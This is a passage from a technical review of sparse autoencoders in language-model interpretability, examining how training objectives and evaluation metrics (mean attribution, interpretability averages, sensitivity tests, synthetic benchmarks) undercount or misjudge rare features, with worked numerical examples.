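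A latent's consistent counterpart in another SAE can still have a different meaning. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a latent for medical topics in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a counterpart for mathematical expressions and code in the full-data SAE.

This matters for rare features because the small budgets contain few examples of them. A concept that appears on one token in a million appears about 5 times in 5 million tokens and about 500 times in 500 million. An SAE could hardly learn a dedicated latent from 5 examples, and lacking one would barely lower its loss recovered. But the matching figures cover whole dictionaries, so they don't show that the unmatched latents were the rare ones.

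The low match rates should also be compared with a baseline. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs trained on identical data from Llama-3-8B, starting from different random weights, shared only about 30% of their latents. If the same were true here, the 28.9% at 50 million tokens would already be close to the highest rate to expect. Shorter training may also explain part of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps and used each selected activation only once, but with a fixed batch size these can't both be true across token budgets.

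In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues selected the SAE's training activations by repeatedly choosing the one farthest from those already selected, instead of sampling at random. With 5 million tokens, this reduced the loss recovered by the SAE in the table from 0.979 to 0.951. But across all the matched comparisons, the method gave the higher interpretability score 79% of the time. It also tended to select large activations, whose average length was 29% above normal at the smallest budget on Gemma-2-2B. These results show that two standard scores can rank the same training samples differently. They don't show that the method captured more rare features, because an unusual activation isn't necessarily a sign of a rare concept.

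### Rankings by mean effect

A ranking scores each latent separately, so a rare latent gets its own entry unless a cutoff removes it first. Delisle and Tan ranked only latents that fired on more than about 1 token in 1,065. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this left 5,098 of the dictionary's 14,336 latents. A cutoff like this is a reasonable way to avoid noisy estimates, but the ranking then contains no information about rare latents.

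Artefacts can then fill the top ranks. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The dominant direction is again the cause. The latents that reconstruct it also point partly in other directions, and those parts have to cancel out. In four models, removing only the part of each top-ranked latent that lay outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

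*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* infers from a mean effect that a layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output, and that most latents in a wide dictionary represent information without influencing what the model does. It compares SAEs with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with about the same $L_0$. Widening the dictionary 64-fold increased the number of latents that fired on more than 1 token in 10,000 from 15,973 to 249,566, a factor of 15.6, but the number of "causal" latents rose only from 328 to 1,427, a factor of 4.35.

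This conclusion depends on what counts as causal. The paper gives latent $i$ the score

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,f_i(x)\right|\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an edit shifts the model's output distribution. This is a mean absolute attribution. A latent is causal if its score is at least 0.0000036, the level that the top 2% of latents reached in the smallest dictionary. The count of 328 is therefore 2% of 16,384 by construction, and the informative result is how the count grows when the threshold stays the same.

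A latent that doesn't fire has zero attribution, so $A_i$ is the firing frequency times the average attribution when the latent fires. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens passes the threshold if that average is 0.00036, but one that fires once in a million tokens needs an average of 3.6. Widening the dictionary at constant $L_0$ lowers the mean firing frequency 64-fold, so a latent that fires at the mean frequency needs an average attribution 64 times larger to pass.

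### How splitting can hide causal latents

The following argument is an inference from that definition and does not come from the paper. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for contracts, and a wider one has separate latents for leases and employment contracts. The two narrower latents have the same direction and strength as the original, and each fires on half of its occasions. The paper computed its scores on 200 prompts, so take an invented case in which contracts appear in two of them:

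| Latent | Prompts in which it fires | Attribution when it fires | Mean over 200 prompts | Counts as causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0000050 | Yes |
| Leases | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 | No |
| Employment contracts | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 | No |

The number of causal latents falls from one to zero, although the model is the same and the two new latents together do exactly what the old one did.

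Splitting could also account for the slow growth in the paper's count. Suppose every latent in the smallest dictionary split evenly into 64 parts. All of a latent's parts would pass the threshold if its original score was at least 64 times the threshold, and otherwise none would. If 22 of the original 328 latents scored that high, the widest dictionary would have 22 × 64 = 1,408 causal latents, close to the reported 1,427. Real splitting is less regular, and the true number may not be near 22. Still, the calculation shows that the count can grow slowly without a limit on the number of directions that matter.

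*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* uses splitting to explain part of its data. With each doubling of dictionary width, the number of causal latents went from 328 to 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. The paper suggests that at 65,536 latents, where the count was lowest, some directions had split into parts that each fell below the threshold. It treats this as a temporary effect and fits its growth curve only to the four largest dictionaries. The researchers tested this explanation only indirectly because they hadn't saved the decoder directions. But if splitting can push latents below the threshold at one width, it can presumably do so at others.

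Three other results in the paper suggest that the count depends heavily on how often latents fire:

- Replacing the trained encoder with a random one, while keeping the decoder directions, made nearly every latent fire and raised the number of causal latents from 328 to 3,040.
- In a separate set of dictionaries whose $L_0$ was allowed to vary with width, the count reached 28,801. The paper attributes this to more latents firing on each token.
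- In a smaller model, the top 5% of latents by mean attribution included 55 of the 56 that earlier work had identified as important for subject–verb agreement. This was on prompts written for that task. On general text, the share recovered fell to 4%.

The subject–verb result is the clearest real example of dilution here, because only the text changed between the two cases while the model, the latents and the score stayed the same.

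The result also depends on the threshold. As the dictionary widened, the number of causal latents grew 4.4-fold at ten times the original threshold. At a tenth of the original, it grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of firing latents. The researchers had decided in advance that the growth factor should stay below 10 at four or more of five thresholds, but it did at only three. They report this as a failed test and argue that lower thresholds admit noise. Splitting would also produce faster growth at lower thresholds, because more of the parts would pass the threshold. In an appendix, they report 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth at a quarter of the original threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth in the main text at three-tenths of it.

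The sample is also too small to measure rare latents reliably. The 200 prompts are at most 512 tokens long, so they contain no more than 102,400 tokens, and a latent that fires once in a million tokens has about a 10% chance of firing in them at all. The paper also lists a setting that restricts attribution to the last token. If this leaves one scored position per prompt, even a latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of getting a nonzero score. One that did fire would pass the threshold with a single attribution of 0.0007, so whether a rare latent counts as causal would depend mostly on chance.

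The measured growth in high-scoring latents still suggests that widening a dictionary adds relatively few latents with a large average influence on general text. These may be the latents an engineer cares about most. But the growth doesn't show that the other latents have no effect when they fire.

### Frequency and causal status

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* tested whether latents that fire more often are more likely to count as causal, as they would be if dilution were the only factor. Across 20 SAEs of four types, the Spearman (rank) correlation between firing frequency and causal status was +0.24. It was +0.74 in TopK SAEs but between −0.70 and −0.10 in the other three types (gated, standard ReLU and p-anneal, a variant that changes its sparsity penalty during training).

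The paper's explanation is that the TopK rule ties how often a latent fires to how strongly it fires, and attribution increases with strength. It therefore treats TopK as an exception and concludes that causal latents in the other types typically fire rarely.

If that is right, the rarer latents' conditional effects must more than make up for their rarity. For example, a latent that fires a tenth as often would need an attribution more than ten times as large to score higher. Such large effects would fit the idea that training retains rare features only when they help a great deal.

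However, if "causal" means the top 2% of latents, as it does at the reference width, the correlations are too large to have been computed across individual latents. The strongest possible Spearman correlation between a continuous variable and membership of a group containing 2% of the items is $\sqrt{3\times 0.02\times 0.98}$, or about 0.24. Values such as −0.70 would be possible if each data point were a whole SAE, but then there would be only about five points for each type, and differences in width or training could easily produce a correlation of either sign. These results are therefore weak evidence that rare latents matter more.

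### Uniform and frequency-weighted interpretability scores

Mean attribution gives rare latents little weight. An average interpretability score can give them too much, because it usually counts every latent equally, however often it fires.

To score one latent, Smith and colleagues showed a language model some texts on which the latent fired strongly, some on which it fired less strongly and some on which it was silent, and asked for an explanation of what activates it. They then gave the model new texts and asked it to estimate how strongly the latent would fire on each. The score $s_i$ is the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the true activations. Because the researchers deliberately include texts on which the latent fires, rarity doesn't dilute the score of an individual latent. It matters only when they average over the $M$ latents in a dictionary:

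$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with the uniform average by imagining a deliberately bad SAE. Most of its latents respond to specific pairs of adjacent tokens, so they are easy to explain, but they contribute little to the reconstruction. A much smaller group, with about as many latents as the activation has dimensions, does most of the reconstruction and is impossible to interpret.

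For a sense of scale, give this SAE 131,072 latents, of which 3,584 are uninterpretable and fire on half of all tokens. Assume that the clear latents score 0.9 and the unclear ones score 0. At most one of the token-pair latents fires on each token. The first row of the table shows the result, and the second shows a milder case in which only 100 latents are unclear:

| Unclear latents | Unclear latents firing per token | Clear latents firing per token | Uniform average | Frequency-weighted average |
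|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1,792 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The first SAE's problem would be visible in its high $L_0$. The second SAE's $L_0$ of 100 is unremarkable, but half of the features active on a typical token are unintelligible.

This concern seems to matter in practice. Smith and colleagues compared several types of SAE on a version of Gemma 2 9B and found that frequent latents tended to be less interpretable at every sparsity level. Uniform averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern across the SAEs, while frequency-weighted averages mostly fell as $L_0$ rose.

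An exception was a JumpReLU variant with an extra penalty on the square of each latent's firing frequency. The team had designed it to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Its weighted score rose beyond a certain $L_0$, and the team couldn't explain why. They also weren't sure that frequent latents should be removed, since some may be meaningful. The penalty might just split a frequent, uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

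Frequency weighting has an advantage in that last case. If a hard-to-interpret latent splits into parts that never fire together and are just as hard to interpret, the parts' frequencies add up to the original frequency, so the weighted average stays the same. The uniform average falls because the dictionary now has more uninterpretable latents. Splitting an interpretable latent raises the uniform average without making the model's activity on any token easier to understand.

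However, frequency weighting nearly removes rare latents from the score. Suppose 100,000 of the 131,072 latents in the milder example each fire on 1 token in 100,000. They make up 76% of the uniform average but only 1% of the weighted one. If they all became uninterpretable, the uniform average would fall from 0.90 to 0.21, and the weighted average from 0.45 to 0.44.

Even a uniform average may leave rare latents out. In earlier work, the team sampled latents uniformly but excluded those below a minimum firing frequency, because there was too little data to score them. The few examples available for a very rare latent are needed both to write its explanation and to test it.

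The right weighting depends on how someone will use the dictionary. The uniform average is the expected score of a randomly chosen latent, which suits an auditor who reads through the dictionary one latent at a time. The frequency-weighted average is the expected score of a randomly chosen *firing*, which suits someone who looks at which latents are active on an ordinary prompt. Smith and colleagues had this second use in mind, and they recommend reporting both averages.

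Neither average accounts for a latent's effect on the output, so a dictionary could score well on both even if the one latent behind a rare and dangerous behaviour were impossible to interpret. An auditor concerned about such behaviour would need to measure the latents' conditional effects first, then assess how interpretable the latents with the largest effects are.

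## What dictionary training does to rare features

An SAE's training loss is averaged over tokens, as are most of the metrics that later score it. Training therefore favours latents for features that fire often, and a rare feature may never get one. Some latents also fire rarely because they fail to fire on much of their own concept, and others seem to be artefacts. The rare latents in a dictionary therefore don't reliably show which rare features the model has.

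### How a feature earns a latent

Consider the L1 loss that Templeton and colleagues used. Suppose a feature has strength $m$ whenever it is present, and its direction is perpendicular to those of the other active features. Without a latent for it, the SAE leaves a squared error of $m^2$. With a latent of strength $a$, the cost is $(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = m - \lambda/2$. The latent then saves $(m-\lambda/2)^2$ each time the feature is present, provided that $m$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, a feature with frequency $p$ is worth

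$$V = p\,\Big(m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Take two invented features, with $\lambda = 2$ and only one latent to spare:

| Feature | Frequency | Strength | Saving when present | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak | 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Rare and strong | 1 in 100,000 | 21 | 400 | 0.004 |

Training assigns the latent to the common feature. It would assign the latent to the rare feature only if that feature appeared on more than 1 token in 10,000 or had a strength above about 64.

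The saving reflects only reconstruction error, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Suppose that ablating the rare feature raises the model's loss by 5 nats each time it fires, while ablating the common one raises it by 0.001 nats. The population-mean effects are then 0.00005 and 0.00001 nats. The rare feature's effect is five times as large even after averaging, but SAE training still favors the common one. The SAE can therefore drop a rare feature that the model kept because it lowered the model's loss.

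Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the general form of this competition. If an SAE devotes $n_i$ latents to feature $i$, its expected loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is present and $L_i$ is the loss on it when it is present. Training divides a fixed total of $N$ latents among the features. When every feature is a single direction of equal strength, the best solution gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features and none to the rest. The derivation assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features are perpendicular. Both assumptions fail to some extent in practice, as they acknowledge.

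Even when it has spare latents, an SAE learns rare features slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient for an isolated feature's direction by the feature's frequency. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to learn equally well. If the frequencies of $K$ features fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, the slowest direction takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long as the fastest. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, narrows this gap, but in a simplified analysis the ratio is still at least $K^{\alpha/2}$. For a million features with $\alpha = 1$, the minimum ratio is a million under plain gradient descent and a thousand under Adam. These results assume the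 latents' activations stay fixed, whereas in real training the activations and directions change together.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues tested how frequency affects which concepts get a latent. For the element, city, animal and food names that they had counted in text, they checked whether each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a dedicated latent. More frequent concepts were more likely to have one. The frequency at which the chance reached 50% was slightly lower than the inverse of the number of live latents, so the number of live latents gives a rough idea of how rare a concept each dictionary can resolve:

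| Dictionary entries | Dead latents | Live latents | Inverse of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

If the pattern continues, finding a dedicated latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. The simple allocation model predicts a similar relationship. Under Zipf's law, the $i$-th most frequent concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, so if a dictionary covers the $N$ most frequent concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. The test covered names in only four categories, and abstract concepts may behave differently.

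The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live latents, because so many of its latents are dead. With a ReLU encoder, a latent gets no gradient from tokens on which it doesn't fire, so one that stops firing altogether can't recover unless the training procedure includes a way to revive it. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

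Some latents counted as dead may only have been very rare. A latent that fires once in 11.7 million tokens has a 43% chance of never firing in the ten-million-token sample, assuming independent firings. The test for dead latents is therefore least reliable for the rarest concepts the dictionary can resolve.

### The dark matter argument

The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argued that such gaps are probably typical. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggests that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly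 13 million already found, and that the missing ones are correspondingly rarer.

Olah compared these rare features to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly. Some may be memorised fragments of text. He acknowledged that rare features are less important because they are uncommon, but he called it a critical open question whether far more efficient forms of dictionary learning could find them. The team asked readers to treat such updates like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

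The argument rests on the assumption that a model has a separate feature for each thing it knows. It might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its business and the words in its name. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary's reconstruction can likewise contain information about a concept that has no dedicated latent, spread over several related latents. The gaps are therefore good evidence that dictionaries lack *latents* for many rare concepts, but weaker evidence that the model has a *feature* for each one.

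### Other sources of missing variance

Researchers also use "dark matter" to mean the variance that an SAE fails to explain. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Rare features could account for some of this, but probably not all. If there were 1.2 billion features whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, and the dictionary contained the 12 million most frequent, the missing 99% would produce only about a fifth of all firings. They would also account for about a fifth of the variance if all features were equally strong.

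The L1 penalty can produce missing variance even when the dictionary has found every feature. In the calculation above, it shrinks each active latent by $\lambda/2$, leaving a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$, which gives 6.25 per active latent, or 1,875 for 300 active latents. They had scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Claude 3 Sonnet's number of dimensions is not public, but in a model with 5,000, this error would be more than a third of the average squared length. This is only a rough estimate because real directions overlap, but the error from shrinkage alone could be about as large as the whole gap.

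*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the model's activation predicted about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The unpredicted part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, which suggests that the SAE itself introduces some of the error. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. A larger dictionary may therefore find many rarer features and still leave much of the error.

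### Common features that absorb capacity

An SAE may also use several latents for a common feature that needs more than one direction. For example, a model might represent time within the week as a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents, because with more latents each one could cover a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore lower its loss more by adding another latent to a common circle than by learning a new rare feature.

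Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In one simulation, so many latents represented a single multi-dimensional feature that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

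The evidence from more realistic cases is mostly reassuring. In the circle experiment, every point was at the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary, as it would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from using more. If real SAEs covered common features with many latents, they should have many latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 such latents in some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. In the dictionary they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead.

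They leave open whether real SAEs waste capacity in this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their estimate of $\alpha$ from two Gemma Scope dictionaries may be too pessimistic. Firing frequency in these dictionaries fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives negative values of $\alpha$ and puts these dictionaries outside the worrying range. Latent frequencies are also only an indirect measure of feature frequencies.

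### Absorption makes a general latent look rare

Absorption can make a latent fire much less often than its concept appears, and the L1 penalty encourages absorption. Suppose that text about algebra contains two perpendicular features, one for mathematics and one for algebra, each with a strength of 5. Two latents would reconstruct them with a total strength of 10, but a single latent that points between the two directions can do so with a strength of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The penalty therefore falls by 29% on every such token if the algebra latent absorbs the mathematics direction and the mathematics latent doesn't fire. Under TopK, absorption instead frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

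If mathematics appears on 1% of tokens and more specific latents replace the general mathematics latent on 95% of those, the general latent fires on only 1 token in 2,000 and looks twenty times rarer than its concept. Its conditional effect is also misleading, because the average covers only the tokens where no specific latent replaces it. On algebra text, ablating the mathematics latent does nothing, while ablating the algebra latent removes both the algebra and mathematics features.

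Unlike splitting, absorption leaves the general latent in the dictionary, but with gaps that are easy to miss. For example, if a mathematics latent does not fire on algebra, the texts it does fire on are still all about mathematics, so reading them does not reveal the gap.

### Measuring sensitivity

To find such gaps, a researcher needs to start from the concept and check whether the latent fires. The chance that it does is called its sensitivity, $S$. Its specificity, $R$, is the chance that the concept is present when the latent fires. The concept's true frequency $c$ then follows from the latent's firing frequency:

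$$c = p\,\frac{R}{S}.$$

A perfectly specific latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 makes its concept look five times rarer than it is.

In the same set of updates, Anthropic researchers measured sensitivity for latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of four concepts. Too few snippets were relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, Claude gave a 10 to a passage about molecules that inhibit axon growth, but the brain sciences latent did not fire on any of its tokens.

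Part of the problem may be that some descriptions are too broad. "Brain sciences", for example, could be too broad a label for a latent that mainly responds to discussions of neuroscience books and courses. Other latents often fired on the missed cases, including one that tended to fire near the word "brain". Several latents may together represent a topic that none represents alone, although the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept this way.

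In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, with no description of the latent. They had the model write 10 similar texts and counted how many activated the latent. Human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine activating excerpts, so poor imitation can't explain most of the failures.

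Tian and colleagues found that most of the latents they tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents were fairly sensitive. Of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with width in seven types of smaller dictionaries. An average of 0.86 would make a typical concept look only about 14% rarer than it is, a much smaller distortion than the Anthropic results suggest. This is probably because Anthropic started from broad concepts, while Tian and colleagues used close imitations of texts that mostly activated the latent strongly.

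Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and firing frequency (−0.06), but they did not test very rare latents. A latent needed at least 15 examples in two million tokens, which excludes most latents that fire on fewer than 1 token in 133,000. They also excluded latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two filters removed 79% of latents from the million-latent dictionaries and 51% from those with 65,000, so the samples compared become more selective as dictionary width increases. They acknowledge that their study misses potentially important rare features.

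### Sensitivity by frequency in TopK dictionaries

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They reported it separately for rare, medium and common latents. As they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and $k$ from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

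To separate the two changes, they trained dictionaries with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$:

| Setting varied | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents allowed per input ($k$) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

The decline came almost entirely from raising $k$. In the widest dictionary, raising $k$ also cut the mean squared error of reconstruction from 1.35 to 0.89, so tuning $k$ for reconstruction alone would have made the rare latents less reliable.

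Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in sensitivity to crowding at the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push out a latent that only just ranked among the top $k$. In one example, a latent ranked 128th, the last place allowed, fell to 155th on a paraphrase. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A modified training objective recovered some of the lost sensitivity in GPT-2.

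Crowding may not fully explain the decline. At large $k$, the lowest-ranked selected latents often have negative scores, which ReLU sets to zero, so the effective cutoff can be zero instead of the $k$-th rank. Raising $k$ also makes latents fire more often, so the latents classed as rare at $k = 128$ may differ from those at $k = 32$, which could account for some of the decline.

The study also uses "rare" in an unusual sense, for latents that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs. With 12,288 latents and at most 128 active at once, the average latent fires on at most about 1% of inputs, so even an average latent can count as rare. The researchers left latents below 0.5% out of the sensitivity averages because they had too little data to measure them reliably. The result therefore doesn't cover a latent that fires once in a million tokens, which is 5,000 times rarer than the lower limit.

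The test may also disadvantage latents that respond to single words. The researchers averaged the activations of all tokens in a text and applied the SAE to the average. In a 50-token text, a feature present on only one token contributes a fiftieth of its strength to that average, which may keep its latent out of the top $k$.

### Ultra-rare latents that share a direction

In the 2023 open-source replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examined a one-layer language model, about 60% of the latents fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and the rest fired at normal rates. Although the ultra-rare latents looked like thousands of separate features, 97.5% of them had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, and a single input activated 95% of them.

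Removing this group of ultra-rare latents lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, and nobody could work out what their shared encoder direction meant. Their decoder directions had almost nothing in common, so the latents detected the same pattern but wrote different vectors into the reconstruction. A second SAE trained from a different random seed learned the same encoder direction, which suggests that the direction reflects some property of the language model. Forcing the SAE to avoid that direction produced another group of ultra-rare latents with a different shared direction.

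One proposed explanation is that these latents were gradually dying. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes it to fire less, so its frequency would keep falling until it reached zero. But late in training, the frequencies in this group drifted upwards, which this explanation does not predict. The size of the group varies widely between SAEs. In one of the original *Towards Monosemanticity* dictionaries, only 7% of latents were ultra-rare and 4% were dead.

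Such a group would distort any count of rare features. A researcher can check for one by comparing the encoder directions of the rarest latents before treating them as separate features. Comparing only the decoder directions would not have revealed the group in this case.

### Tests with known features

In a real language model, a missing latent may mean that the SAE failed or that the model has no such feature. Synthetic data removes this ambiguity because researchers choose the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features overlap, some tend to occur together, and some can appear only when a more general one is present. Every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so the benchmark should be easier than a real model in that respect.

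SAEs still made many errors. The researchers matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well its firings detected that feature. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes that had access to the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't use. The SAEs that reconstructed best, which choose their latents one at a time, were poor at detecting individual features.

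These scores show little about the rarest features. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features can't have their own latent. The F1 score averages over latents and leaves out any feature that no latent matches, so an SAE could miss every rare feature and still score 1.

Vafaii and colleagues ran a more relevant test, with 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features. They scored detection separately for the least frequent quarter, whether or not the SAE had learned those features well. Their method, BeFOND, detected these rare features better than the standard SAEs. It corrects for the smaller gradients of rare features and also infers activations in repeated steps instead of a single pass. BeFOND also scored higher across all features overall, so its advantage on the rare ones isn't clear evidence that slow learning was the standard SAEs' main problem.

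Even the rarest features in this benchmark are not very rare. Their firing probability is about 1 in 2,000, so each appears about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. A feature that fired once in a million samples would appear only about 200 times. Researchers could lower the firing probabilities to include features that rare, but they would probably need a wider dictionary and more data to give an SAE a fair chance of learning them.

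## Scoring a rare feature without diluting it

If a dictionary has a latent for a rare feature, a researcher can avoid dilution by measuring the latent's effect only where it fires. This conditional effect doesn't shrink as the latent fires less often. However, the estimate usually comes from few observations, and a search through a large dictionary will turn up many latents that look important by chance.

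### Measuring the effect where the latent fires

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE's encoder over a large body of text. Record every token on which the latent fires, with its strength and its document.
2. Draw a random sample of these firings, or take all of them if there are few.
3. Run each sampled document with and without the edit, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in both runs. Record how the output changes at the firing token and at later ones.
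4. Average the changes, and report the firing frequency, the conditional effect and the number of firings side by side.

Here is such a report for latents A and B from earlier and for an invented latent C, which fires as rarely as B but has almost no effect. The text is 10 million tokens long.

| Latent | Firing frequency | Firings found | Conditional effect | Population-mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
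| A | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.001 nats |
| B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 nats | 0.000005 nats |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.00000001 nats |

B and C both score far below A on the population mean. The conditional effect separates B from C, but both estimates are rough because each is based on few firings.

Finding the firings takes most of the compute. If documents are 1,000 tokens long, the scan takes 10,000 runs of the model, but the same runs cover every latent in the dictionary. Ablating B then takes at most 10 more runs. Ablating it in every document would take 10,000, and at least 9,990 of those would show exactly zero effect. For a dictionary of 100,000 latents, ten ablations each would still take a million runs. Attribution needs only one backward pass per document, so a researcher can use it to choose candidates and then check them with ablation.

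The sample should include weak firings as well as strong ones. People often look only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and an average over those would overstate its typical effect. But an average over all firings can dilute a large effect that occurs only in the strong ones. If a latent fires 1,000 times, with no effect on 950 weak firings and an effect of 4 nats on 50 strong ones, its average effect per firing is only 0.2 nats. Reporting the effect separately for weak, medium and strong firings would show where it occurs.

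### Multiplying before averaging

Estimating a latent's attribution requires multiplying its activation by the model's gradient on each input, then averaging the products. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient leaves out the covariance between activation and gradient, as the earlier formula showed.

Take a latent that is either silent or active with strength $m$, and let $g = d\cdot\nabla F$ be the model's sensitivity to its direction. The two calculations are

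$$\mathbb{E}[f g] = p\,m\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid f>0], \qquad \mathbb{E}[f]\;\mathbb{E}[g] = p\,m\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

The second one uses the sensitivity over all inputs instead of the sensitivity where the latent fires. A rare latent is inactive on almost all inputs.

Suppose a latent fires on 1 prompt in 100 with a strength of 8. The model's sensitivity to it is 0.3 on those prompts and −0.01 on the others, so the average sensitivity is −0.0069. The average attribution of a zero ablation is −0.01 × 8 × 0.3 = −0.024. Multiplying the average change in activation by the average sensitivity instead gives −0.08 × −0.0069, or about +0.0006, which is about 40 times too small and has the wrong sign.

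Guo and colleagues give a formula for the size of the covariance relative to the product of the means. For an ablation at one position, it is

$$\frac{|\mathrm{cov}(f,g)|}{|\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g]|} = |\mathrm{corr}(f,g)| \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(f)}{|\mathbb{E}[f]|} \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(g)}{|\mathbb{E}[g]|}.$$

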